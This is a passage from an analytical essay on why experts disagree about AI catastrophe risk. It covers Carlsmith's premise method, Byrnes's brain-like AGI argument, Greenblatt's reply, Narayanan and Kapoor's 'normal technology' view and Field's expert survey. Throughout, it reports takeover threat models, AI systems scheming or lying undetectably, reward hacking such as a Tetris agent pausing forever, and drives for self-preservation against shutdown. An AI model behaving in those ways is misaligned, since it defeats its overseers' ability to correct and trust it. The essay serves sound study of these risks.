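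Listing premises also shows where people agree. Open Philanthropy sought reviews of Carlsmith's draft from a range of people, including Nate Soares, several academics and, later, a group of superforecasters. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. A reader can use the table to see whether Soares and a more sceptical reviewer disagree about the chance that anyone will build these systems or about what happens once they exist.

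A list of premises also makes it harder to dismiss an opponent's whole outlook. A moderate who finds Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden takeoff absurd might be tempted to ignore the rest of his argument. If she has to assign a probability to each of Carlsmith's premises, she may give the third a higher one than Carlsmith did and find that she has more in common with Yudkowsky than she supposed.

The online discussion under MIRI's *The Problem* shows how splitting a premise can sharpen an argument. A pessimist had made much the same point as Harms's asteroid analogy, comparing AI systems to dragons that grow, quickly or slowly, until they can burn down the city that raised them. A critic replied that this fails to distinguish the level of ability at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which a plot would succeed. If plotting starts at a much lower level, developers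 can study it in weak systems and test remedies. If it starts at a much higher level, people will have highly capable systems that are not plotting against them and can help with safety research. The worst case is that AI systems reach both levels together, and the critic accepted that very rapid progress makes this more likely in calendar time. So takeoff speed matters in his argument because it determines how much time separates reaching one level from reaching the other.

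### Estimates that are not really conditional

Carlsmith's method of multiplying the premises' probabilities is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. The main objection is that people rarely estimate these conditional probabilities. When asked about the fifth premise, they tend to picture a world much like the present one and estimate the premise's probability almost independently of the first four.

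The error can be large. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and that each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each step alone will give it a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. But if the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the fourth 90%. The correct chance of all four is about 33%, more than five times as high.

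Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes him suggesting that it misled the election forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages by imagining the weak candidate of his original model, when he should have imagined one who had already won everything up to March. Yudkowsky thinks that people who know the rule still go wrong, because supposing that something has happened changes their expectations much less than seeing it happen.

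Reluctance to assign high probabilities lowers estimates further. Arbital's online reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. People who have learned to distrust high confidence might refuse to give probabilities that high. But anyone who always refuses can make almost any event look improbable by adding more steps.

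Carlsmith raises both problems himself. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence, because he had tried to make the two versions consistent and admits he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. But assessing the argument without splitting it into premises would not remove the difficulty. He told a commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires.

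Restating the total as the chance of no catastrophe helps a little. One reader of the same draft pointed out that a 5% risk means about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, and found this far too confident. Someone who reacts this way to her own total should suspect that one of her step estimates is too low, though she can't tell which from the reaction alone.

Carlsmith also treats his total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He added a percentage point or two for this. Soares thought it might be more natural to picture many routes to catastrophe than a single chain of events. If so, the probabilities to multiply would be those of the several things that must go right for people to survive.

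### Rescues that fail together

Another pessimist took a similar view in the discussion under *The Problem*, which he had helped to edit. He listed some of the ways critics had said people might use a few years of near-human AI to avoid disaster: tools that reveal what an AI system is thinking, a pause just before superintelligence, slightly superhuman systems that solve alignment, and AI systems kind enough to keep some people alive. He gave each some chance of working, but he did not compound those chances because he expected the approaches to fail together.

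If five rescues each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%. His position is therefore coherent, but it includes no reason to expect such close correlation. One possible reason is that many of the rescues depend on the same companies acting carefully under pressure.

The moderate who replied denied that catastrophe is the default from which people need rescuing; he did not argue that the rescues are independent. He gave about a 60% chance that AI systems will not scheme against people until somewhat after they surpass the top human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also have a decent amount of time with systems at that level and could hand alignment work over to them. That implies a little under 60% for the second part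 given the first. Adding other good outcomes made the overall question feel to him more like a coin toss.

This is a strong answer to the point about correlation, because the chance that at least one rescue works cannot be lower than the chance of the likeliest one. If the moderate's main path really has a 35% chance, correlation among the others cannot bring the total below 35%. He allowed that some risks would remain even on this path. The pessimist would have to dispute the 35% itself. Another participant rightly asked what supported the 60% behind it, since the moderate had given only a brief reason. Takeoff speed affects the second part of his estimate, because a very fast takeoff would leave no time to hand over the work.

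Correlation can also favour optimists. The pessimist with the dragons also imagined that two dozen things change between the last AI system that is safe to get wrong and the first that is not, and doubted that developers would prepare correctly for all of them. If developers had a 95% chance of handling each change, and the changes were independent, they would handle all 24 only 29% of the time. If success with one change makes success with the others more likely, their chances are better. Someone who expects rescues to fail together because they share a cause should also ask whether safety measures might succeed together for a similar reason.

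The correlation discussed so far is between events in the world, as one person pictures them. Beliefs can also be correlated across people, even when the events they concern are not. In some countries, people who want lower taxes also tend to want looser gun laws, though nobody thinks that cutting taxes loosens gun laws. Events can also be correlated without causing disagreement, since everyone knows that a storm tends to flood basements and stop trains. A person who ignores correlation between events will get her own overall estimate wrong, while an analyst who ignores correlation between beliefs may misjudge why people's estimates differ, even if each person has calculated theirs correctly.

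Suppose a survey finds that everyone who agrees with the reader who put Carlsmith's third premise at 90% also agrees with her 80% on his fifth, while everyone else agrees with Carlsmith on both. Comparing her numbers with his gives a factor of 2.25 for the third premise and 2 for the fifth, even if all the numbers are properly conditional. But if both of her numbers come from a low opinion of AI companies, good news about those companies would lower them together, and the two premises don't contribute separately to her disagreement. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk, many of them friends and colleagues, are heavily selected for being worried about it, which could produce a similar pattern in his own estimates.

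One way to find out is to ask her to suppose that the third premise is false, or much less likely than she thinks, and then estimate the rest again. The result can depend on which premise she revises first. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar when it asks forecasters how particular events would change their estimates.

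## The view that one belief about intelligence produces both fast takeoff and alignment pessimism

In the last example, a low opinion of AI companies affected two of the reader's numbers. A belief about what intelligence is could affect even more of them. Suppose a person thinks that general intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. She might conclude that AI will become far more capable soon after someone discovers the method. She might also conclude, by a separate argument from the same belief, that the resulting systems will be hard to align. Her expectation of a fast takeoff and her pessimism about alignment would then have a common cause.

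Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, holds this combination of views and has written out his reasoning. He published *Foom & Doom 1*, about takeoff, and *Foom & Doom 2*, about alignment, on the same day in June 2025. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety think large language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He does not, and this is his short explanation for disagreeing with them. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", a future kind of AI that would learn using the same tricks as the human brain.

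### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning method repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building the whole brain must fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to add to them after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this one brain design invented science, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

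On this view, intelligence is mainly the ability to figure out how to do unfamiliar things. Economists typically expect people to do new research each time AI enters a new industry, while many AI researchers expect AI systems to do that research themselves. Byrnes expects that this research won't be needed. A person learning to operate a robot by remote control improves within a few hours, without needing a new kind of brain. Byrnes thinks a single AGI design could learn any job in the same way.

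Byrnes's idea of AGI is correspondingly demanding. One example he gives of what present systems cannot do is found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. When a commenter objected that almost no human could do this either, Byrnes answered that he had meant it as an illustration, not a definition. He expects brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, with little confidence in the range. He therefore breaks the usual pattern by combining a very fast takeoff with a starting date that may be decades away.

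### From the core to a sharp takeoff

Byrnes's case for a sharp takeoff rests on two estimates, neither of which assumes that AI improves itself. The first is his guess that a brain-like system could learn everything from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming card, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. He bases this guess on his view of how much computation the brain does, and he does not defend it in the post.

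The other is about research effort. He thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, its developers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, also predicts a sharp takeoff, but with millions of person-years of research over the same stage of development.

Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which soon gives them abilities close to those of people but leaves it unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system could not gain human abilities this way, so any obstacle that might keep it from superintelligence would, he argues, already have kept it from useful work. Once it reached the human level, its developers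 could run it faster, enlarge it and make many copies.

Byrnes puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent at two years or less. A system could even pass both points in the same week, if a single training run carries it that far. His reasoning is unusual, as a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helps to show. The formula divides the effort that goes into improving an AI system by the difficulty of improving it to get the rate at which its intelligence grows. *AI 2027* predicts a fast takeoff because AI systems that do research would increase the effort even faster than the difficulty rises. Byrnes predicts one because he expects the difficulty to be low, so that an ordinary amount of effort is enough. AI systems that do excellent research might shorten the takeoff further, but he thinks the critical part would be over by then, since whatever made them good at research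 would also have made them good at everything else.

Several of Byrnes's other beliefs follow from the same estimates. If training takes that little compute, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and governments would gain little by monitoring large data centres. Byrnes also expects little from AI-assisted alignment research. He argues that by the time brain-like systems could contribute to it, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. He thinks a careful developer with a long lead and good secrecy could stretch the takeoff by months, but not years.

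The estimate for computing power is easier to attack. One commenter under the first post noted that the brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. An artificial system that needed a one-byte number for each would take up 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a top gaming card. Even with a hundredth as many numbers, stored at very low precision, it would need about 250 gigabytes, or eight such cards. The calculation assumes that each connection corresponds to one number in an artificial network, and nobody knows whether it does. Byrnes adds in a footnote that he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips, and the smaller system would fit on those. If the larger figure is right, far fewer groups could train such a system, and his pessimism about regulation would lose much of its support.

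### From the core to alignment pessimism

In Byrnes's account, takeoff is sharp largely because brain-like AI does not learn by imitation. He thinks alignment is hard for the same reason.

He asks why an AI system takes a particular step in a skilful plan. For a current language model, he says, 99% of the answer is that a person would have done something similar. For a brain-like system, 99% of the answer would be that the step belongs to a plan the system wants to carry out because of the rewards it has received. He gives partly invented numbers for a model that has to produce a difficult mathematical proof. Before training, its chance of success might be one in 10^50. Training on human text raises the chance to 0.1%, and later training with rewards raises it to 30%, so imitation improves the chance by a factor of about 10^47 and reward by a factor of only a few hundred.

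This matters for safety because people who behave kindly in writing usually mean it, and a model that imitates them picks up much of that kindness along with their skills, while a system that learns from reward alone does not. Byrnes imagines watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants, but would not come to want the same thing or to wish Ahmed well. Most people react in these ways because evolution built social drives into the brain. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit unless its developers built something similar into its rewards.

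Nobody yet knows how to do this. The rewards would have to be written as code, and systems trained on simple rewards often satisfy the code but not the intention behind it. For instance, a program rewarded for not losing at Tetris learned to pause the game forever. Punishing bad behaviour instead faces the problem Carlsmith raises of lies that developers cannot detect.

Byrnes also expects a brain-like system to keep learning after its release, so one that began with good intentions could acquire different ones. A weaker AI system could not easily supervise it. If it had spent six months building a company, the supervisor would have to learn nearly everything the stronger system had learned to judge a single decision. These difficulties would remain at any takeoff speed.

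Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, although both believe that intelligence has a core. Byrnes thinks developers will be able to write an AI system's basic drives directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through such drives. He also suspects that human compassion comes from something equivalent to a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code, which researchers might one day work out. Their shared belief therefore accounts for some pessimism about alignment but not for its degree.

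### Changing one belief at a time

Byrnes considers what would follow if he were wrong about speed. He supposes that mediocre human-level AGIs spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrives. He thinks that the superintelligence could still outbid or crush all of them, and that adding intermediate stages would not help unless progress were far more gradual than he finds plausible.

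That argument is about power, but his reasons for pessimism about alignment would also hold in a slower takeoff. He says he is not held back by the lack of a weak, scheming AI to experiment on. Extra years would give researchers more time to work out what to write in the reward code, and he does think a delay would help. His estimate of the danger would presumably fall somewhat, but he would still think that alignment was unsolved and that the default result was a hostile system.

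He also expects that if language models did reach AGI, developers would have got there by relying more on reward and less on imitation, and by letting systems keep learning. In his view, these changes would remove the features that make today's models fairly well behaved. So he would largely keep his pessimism about alignment even if he gave up his forecast of a new kind of AI. That pessimism seems to rest on the belief that any system able to go far beyond human knowledge has to learn mainly from reward.

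Companies already train language models more heavily with rewards than they used to, which gives some direct evidence on this. Byrnes cites reports from users that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. A commenter replied that Anthropic had noticed such behaviour in Claude 3.7 and greatly reduced it in Claude 4. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix cheating they can see, but like Carlsmith he doubts that fewer visible faults would mean better goals.

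If people reasoned this way, a survey would give a misleading picture of why they disagree about risk. Suppose that half of a hundred researchers believe in the core, expect a takeoff of months and put the risk of catastrophe at 80%, while the others reject it, expect a takeoff of years and put the risk at 20%. Takeoff speed would predict the risk estimates perfectly and appear to explain the whole sixty-point gap. But if the believers learned only that takeoff would take years, and their estimates fell to 70%, their belief about speed would account for ten of those points.

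### What Yudkowsky and Christiano thought they disagreed about

Yudkowsky and Christiano had already traced their disagreement about takeoff to similar beliefs in a long written exchange in late 2021. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about how intelligence works. He argued that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the moon, and he expected AI to make a comparable leap once it acquired something that existing systems lacked. Christiano did not think that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, was missing anything of that kind. He expected its successors to improve steadily up to the human level and past it.

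They also disagreed about how technologies improve. Christiano argued that before anyone builds a machine that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, because so many people are competing for the profits. Yudkowsky answered that the economy as a whole grows smoothly but progress on individual inventions is often uneven, and that a smooth trend is much easier to see in hindsight than to predict.

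A person can hold either of these beliefs without the other. Someone could think intelligence has no core and still expect sudden inventions, or think it has one but expect engineers to approach it in small steps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky expected similar things from the next few years, so they had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on. The one they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano put the chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported that their systems had reached that level. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two on their stated bounds. It is also weak evidence for a missing core, because both companies used language models rather than a new kind of AI.

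Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky's core view but thinks he put too much weight on AI systems that improve themselves. He also answers an objection he considers typical of Christiano, that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear all at once, but notes that nobody put wheels on suitcases for many years, and that nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof might turn out to be short.

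Christiano also has an argument that does not depend on language models. AI systems could have advantages in speed, size and the ability to make copies before they match people in other respects. These advantages could make up for their weaknesses, so AI would become useful gradually. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research, and he says he cannot think of one.

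### A moderate's reply

In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on reducing the risk from misaligned AI, argued that the first brain-like systems would be much less efficient than the brain. They might need a thousand times as much computing power to match the best human experts, though they would already surpass them at some tasks. Improving the method would take time, and companies would meanwhile run the inefficient version in their largest data centres. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

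He also doubts that a simple core implies a short takeoff. He says the core of a modern language model could be explained in a guide of about thirty pages, yet getting from there to present systems took many years of research. He also disputes the example of Go, which MIRI's researchers offer as a case of rapid progress through the human range. Programs took many years to get from weak to strong human play, and he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

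Developers might also combine the new method with language models, or train it on human text, which would make it useful earlier and the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes thinks a system that copied human text would learn less, just as a person who hears something puzzling says "huh?" instead of repeating it. His claim covers only the period after brain-like AI begins to do things that language models cannot. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played well but did not approach the best humans. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison conflicts with the rest of Byrnes's account. If language models are as good at ordinary work as those programs were at Go, they will automate a good deal of it before the new kind of AI appears, and superintelligence will not arrive in a world much like today's.

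Another commenter argued that because evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at the time, the human brain must have come from a series of improvements, perhaps twenty, and that AI might pass through similar stages as researchers discover each one. A third replied that someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place, even though engineers originally improved the engine step by step. Both points are sound, so the history of the brain does not settle how engineers will rediscover its methods. Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will come first but thinks they might precede superintelligence by only a few person-years of work.

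Byrnes's and Greenblatt's explanations of their own views do not match. Byrnes says he came to understand the optimists by imagining that Claude, Anthropic's language model, keeps getting smarter and loses its remaining oddities. Much of what Christiano and the people at Redwood write then begins to make sense to him. But Greenblatt says that he doesn't feel strongly that language models will scale to superintelligence, and that little in his outlook depends on it. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gives about a 65% chance that language models will have been the main route. He gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligence will come basically from scaling them up, and says he is even less sure of that figure.

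He expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of closer to a decade, mainly because he thinks progress depends on computing power and because new technologies usually appear first in poor versions. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with modest computing power will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He also thinks the enormous investment in AI favors a slower takeoff, but only by about two to one, since Yudkowsky had expected AI to have little economic effect before takeoff. For anyone who accepts both figures, this roughly cancels out the result of the mathematics prediction.

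Greenblatt also separates alignment from takeoff speed. Byrnes had reported him as saying that the change from MuZero, a game-playing system trained on rewards, to language models was continuous, and had found this baffling because the two differ so much in safety. Greenblatt answered that a change can matter a great deal for alignment without breaking the overall trend in capability. He expects many current safety methods, including training on human feedback and tools for examining a model's internals, to carry over to a new kind of AI, but he could give up that expectation without changing his takeoff forecast.

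A single belief about intelligence therefore explains Byrnes's views much better than it explains Greenblatt's. If language models turned out to be unable to reach AGI, Byrnes would lose his explanation of why moderates are calmer, but Greenblatt says the takeoff he expects would not change much. If they turned out to be able to reach it, that would undermine Byrnes's reasons for expecting a sharp takeoff, but he would still be pessimistic about alignment. Whether language models can reach AGI, which Byrnes regards as the source of their disagreement, may be a crux for his view of takeoff speed but not for either man's view of the danger.

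## The view that whole worldviews are what divide people

Greenblatt and MIRI's researchers draw opposite lessons from the same history of Go programs about how quickly AI will pass the human level. Some people think such disagreements start with differences in which comparisons people trust, how much weight they give to long theoretical arguments, and whom they learn from. On this view, their opinions about takeoff speed, agency and institutions follow from those habits.

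For example, someone who relies on the history of electricity and the internet tends to expect AI to spread over decades, remain a tool that people operate, and leave governments time to write rules for it. Someone who relies on arguments about what an ideal goal-seeking system would do tends to expect the opposite on all three points. Both can form these expectations without starting from an opinion about takeoff.

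Byrnes's belief in a simple core of intelligence also leads to several of his other beliefs, but it is a single factual claim that a discovery could refute. If neuroscientists showed that the cortex uses hundreds of unrelated learning methods, he would have to reconsider his forecast of a sharp takeoff. A worldview is harder to refute because it affects what a person counts as evidence, so two people who disagree may both become more confident after the same news. Worldviews are also supposed to explain why people give the answers that RAND groups into archetypes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has run structured debates between worried and unworried forecasters, also names worldviews as a likely source of their disagreement.

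### How much weight to give an argument

*More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes two approaches to machine learning safety, which Steinhardt calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and study problems that are already serious or that are minor now but likely to grow. People who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to consider thought experiments that would be implausible with present systems, such as Bostrom's AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Steinhardt found that the two groups mostly make "wildly different predictions" about the main dangers and how to deal with them. Committed engineers tend to think the philosophers are confused, and committed philosophers tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant.

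In a later post, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigned weights to different guides to future machine-learning systems. He gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies or ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. He thinks many people give current systems at least five times as much weight as thought experiments, or the reverse, and that neither extreme is defensible because successful forecasters usually average over many worldviews.

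An invented example shows how much these weights can matter. Two researchers agree that current systems, taken alone, suggest a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that thought experiments, taken alone, suggest 80%. One gives current systems five times the weight of thought experiments and arrives at 15%. The other reverses the weights and arrives at 67%. Steinhardt's ratio of two to one in favor of current systems gives 28%. The researchers could debate every premise, including takeoff speed, without closing the gap between their estimates, because they disagree only about the weights.

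A commenter on the post doubted that such weights mean much in the abstract. He argued that future systems will probably be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others, so the right weight depends on the question. Steinhardt accepted that concrete disagreements are better, but thought that some people would strongly dispute his list even in the abstract, and that giving numbers brought those disputes into the open. Both points can be right, but a person's weights do not amount to a worldview if they change a great deal from one question to the next.

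Steinhardt's own case also shows that a person can change these habits. He started mostly on the engineering side and came to take thought experiments more seriously after years of discussion and watching the field develop. His biggest remaining disagreement with the philosophy approach is partly factual. In his outline of the series, he says he thinks well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. Collier and Harms disagreed about nearly the same thing, whether lessons from weak AI carry over to strong AI. So part of the apparent difference in outlook may be a disagreement about generalization, which researchers can test.

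### AI as normal technology

The best-known position that its holders call a worldview comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. By "normal" they mean that people should think about AI in the same way as other powerful technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet.

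Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis as a claim about cause and effect in a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Better AI affects society only after companies have built products with it, users have learned to work with those products, and organisations and laws have adapted. Each stage has its own speed limits, many of which lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

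This thesis comes with opinions on most of the companion beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow takeoff in economic output even if capability rises quickly. They think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that control does not seem particularly hard. They want institutions to focus on the stage at which people deploy AI. In their account, assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions reinforce one another and form a "tight bundle". They warn against looking for a midpoint between their view and that of *AI 2027* because a mixture may contradict itself. If they are wrong, they think they are more likely to be wrong about the whole view than slightly wrong.

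Narayanan and Kapoor's exchanges with the *AI 2027* team give some support to this description. When the team asks what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. When pressed for a scenario for 2035 or 2045, they reply that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. Scott Alexander, a member of the team, treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think outside bottlenecks would prevent it from leading to superintelligence.

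The two sides also used different comparisons in discussing whether AI could far outdo people at predicting elections. Alexander argued that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison with biology misses the point. They say that human abilities depend on the tools people have mastered, including AI, and that a trained team with simple software can already learn nearly everything the data can show.

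The two sides also interpret doctors' use of AI differently. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions as evidence that people are bypassing cautious institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They conclude that adoption is slow and mostly mundane. Each side cites the figure that suits its view, as the worldview explanation would predict. But a better survey of what doctors do could settle much of this disagreement, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for better measurement.

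Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to doubt that the beliefs in a worldview are closely linked. Their economic argument concerns barriers to adoption, and their safety argument concerns control of AI systems. They say that the two hardly overlap once a reader grants a few basic premises, and that a person can coherently accept one without the other. A reader might agree, for example, that hospitals will adopt AI slowly and still think that a laboratory could lose control of a system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, so their worldview, too, depends partly on a factual question.

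The AI Futures Project calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", but explains it with a forecast. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the barriers they describe. If the forecast is the source of the disagreement, the common-cause view describes the dispute better than the worldview explanation, and belief in a fast takeoff in capability is close to the centre of the dispute.

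Later that year the two sides wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through slow interaction with the real world, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that AI progress will accelerate sharply once AI research is automated. Three contributors to *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

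Some of the participants had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. All of them thought that AI might match expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. A participant's worldview was therefore little help in predicting what they expected of the next few years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, raises a similar doubt about the longer term. Its writer notes that Narayanan, in an interview, seemed to foresee AI systems that chief executives could trust with most of their big decisions, and finds it hard to call such systems normal.

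Some people with distinctive outlooks belong to neither camp. The writer Matthew Barnett says that his disagreements with the standard case for AI risk are "all over the place", and lists about a dozen. He doubts that AI systems will suddenly turn on people after seeming loyal, that developers get only one critical try, and that human disempowerment would be as bad as others assume. These disagreements are hard to reduce to one crux, which favours the worldview explanation. But Barnett also expects AI systems to pursue goals and become far more powerful than people, and he thinks a takeoff lasting months or a few years is plausible. His views on speed and agency are close to those of many worried people, unlike what the bundle described above would suggest.

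### Field's survey

These examples come from people who write about AI for a living, whose views may be more consistent than those of most experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for worldviews among a wider group. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large research conference, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

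Field based his questions on 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented standard arguments about AI risk to experts. He transcribed the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

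| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
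| 5. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

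Field then drew a network of the most strongly correlated answers. It contains statements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and a question about when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". A line joins two items if their correlation is at least 0.25 and the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that unrelated answers would show a correlation that large less than one time in twenty.

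He concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk. They want AGI sooner and know less about AI safety. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, want researchers to take catastrophe seriously, and are more likely to work on safety.

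Respondents more familiar with the safety literature were more likely to hold the second view. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The result also fits the worldview explanation, in which people's opinions depend on whom they learn from. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

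Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field reads this as a sign of robust worldviews, but the support is weak. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading might not change anyone's mind, whatever kind of beliefs they hold.

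The sample of safety researchers is smaller still. All nine of their averages are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7, for example), which suggests that they come from just seven people. Most of the group had attended the same fellowship, so their agreement may reflect the fellowship more than the views of safety researchers in general. Field also acknowledges that, because the response rate was low, the results may overrepresent experts who were already interested in AI safety.

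None of the nine statements concerns takeoff speed. Statement 1 is about how far away AGI is, and the question about timing asks when people should build AGI, not when they expect it to be built. So Field can't tell whether people in the "agent" cluster expect a faster takeoff, or whether takeoff speed would predict worry better than his clusters do.

Field's two clusters do not separate pessimists from moderates. Soares and Hubinger would probably answer most of the nine statements similarly and end up in the same cluster, despite the gap between their risk estimates. The survey is more informative about what separates sceptics from everyone else.

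Even there, safety researchers rated the statement about self-preservation, which is central to the "agent" view, only about 0.4 points higher than academics did. The gap was about 1.7 points on whether people overstate the risks and 1.6 on whether people can always turn AI systems off. These differences are rough because there were so few safety researchers, but they suggest that many academics expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and also expect people to cope with it.

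### Two types or a sliding scale

Field describes two distinct worldviews, but correlated answers may also come from a single scale on which most people are somewhere in the middle.

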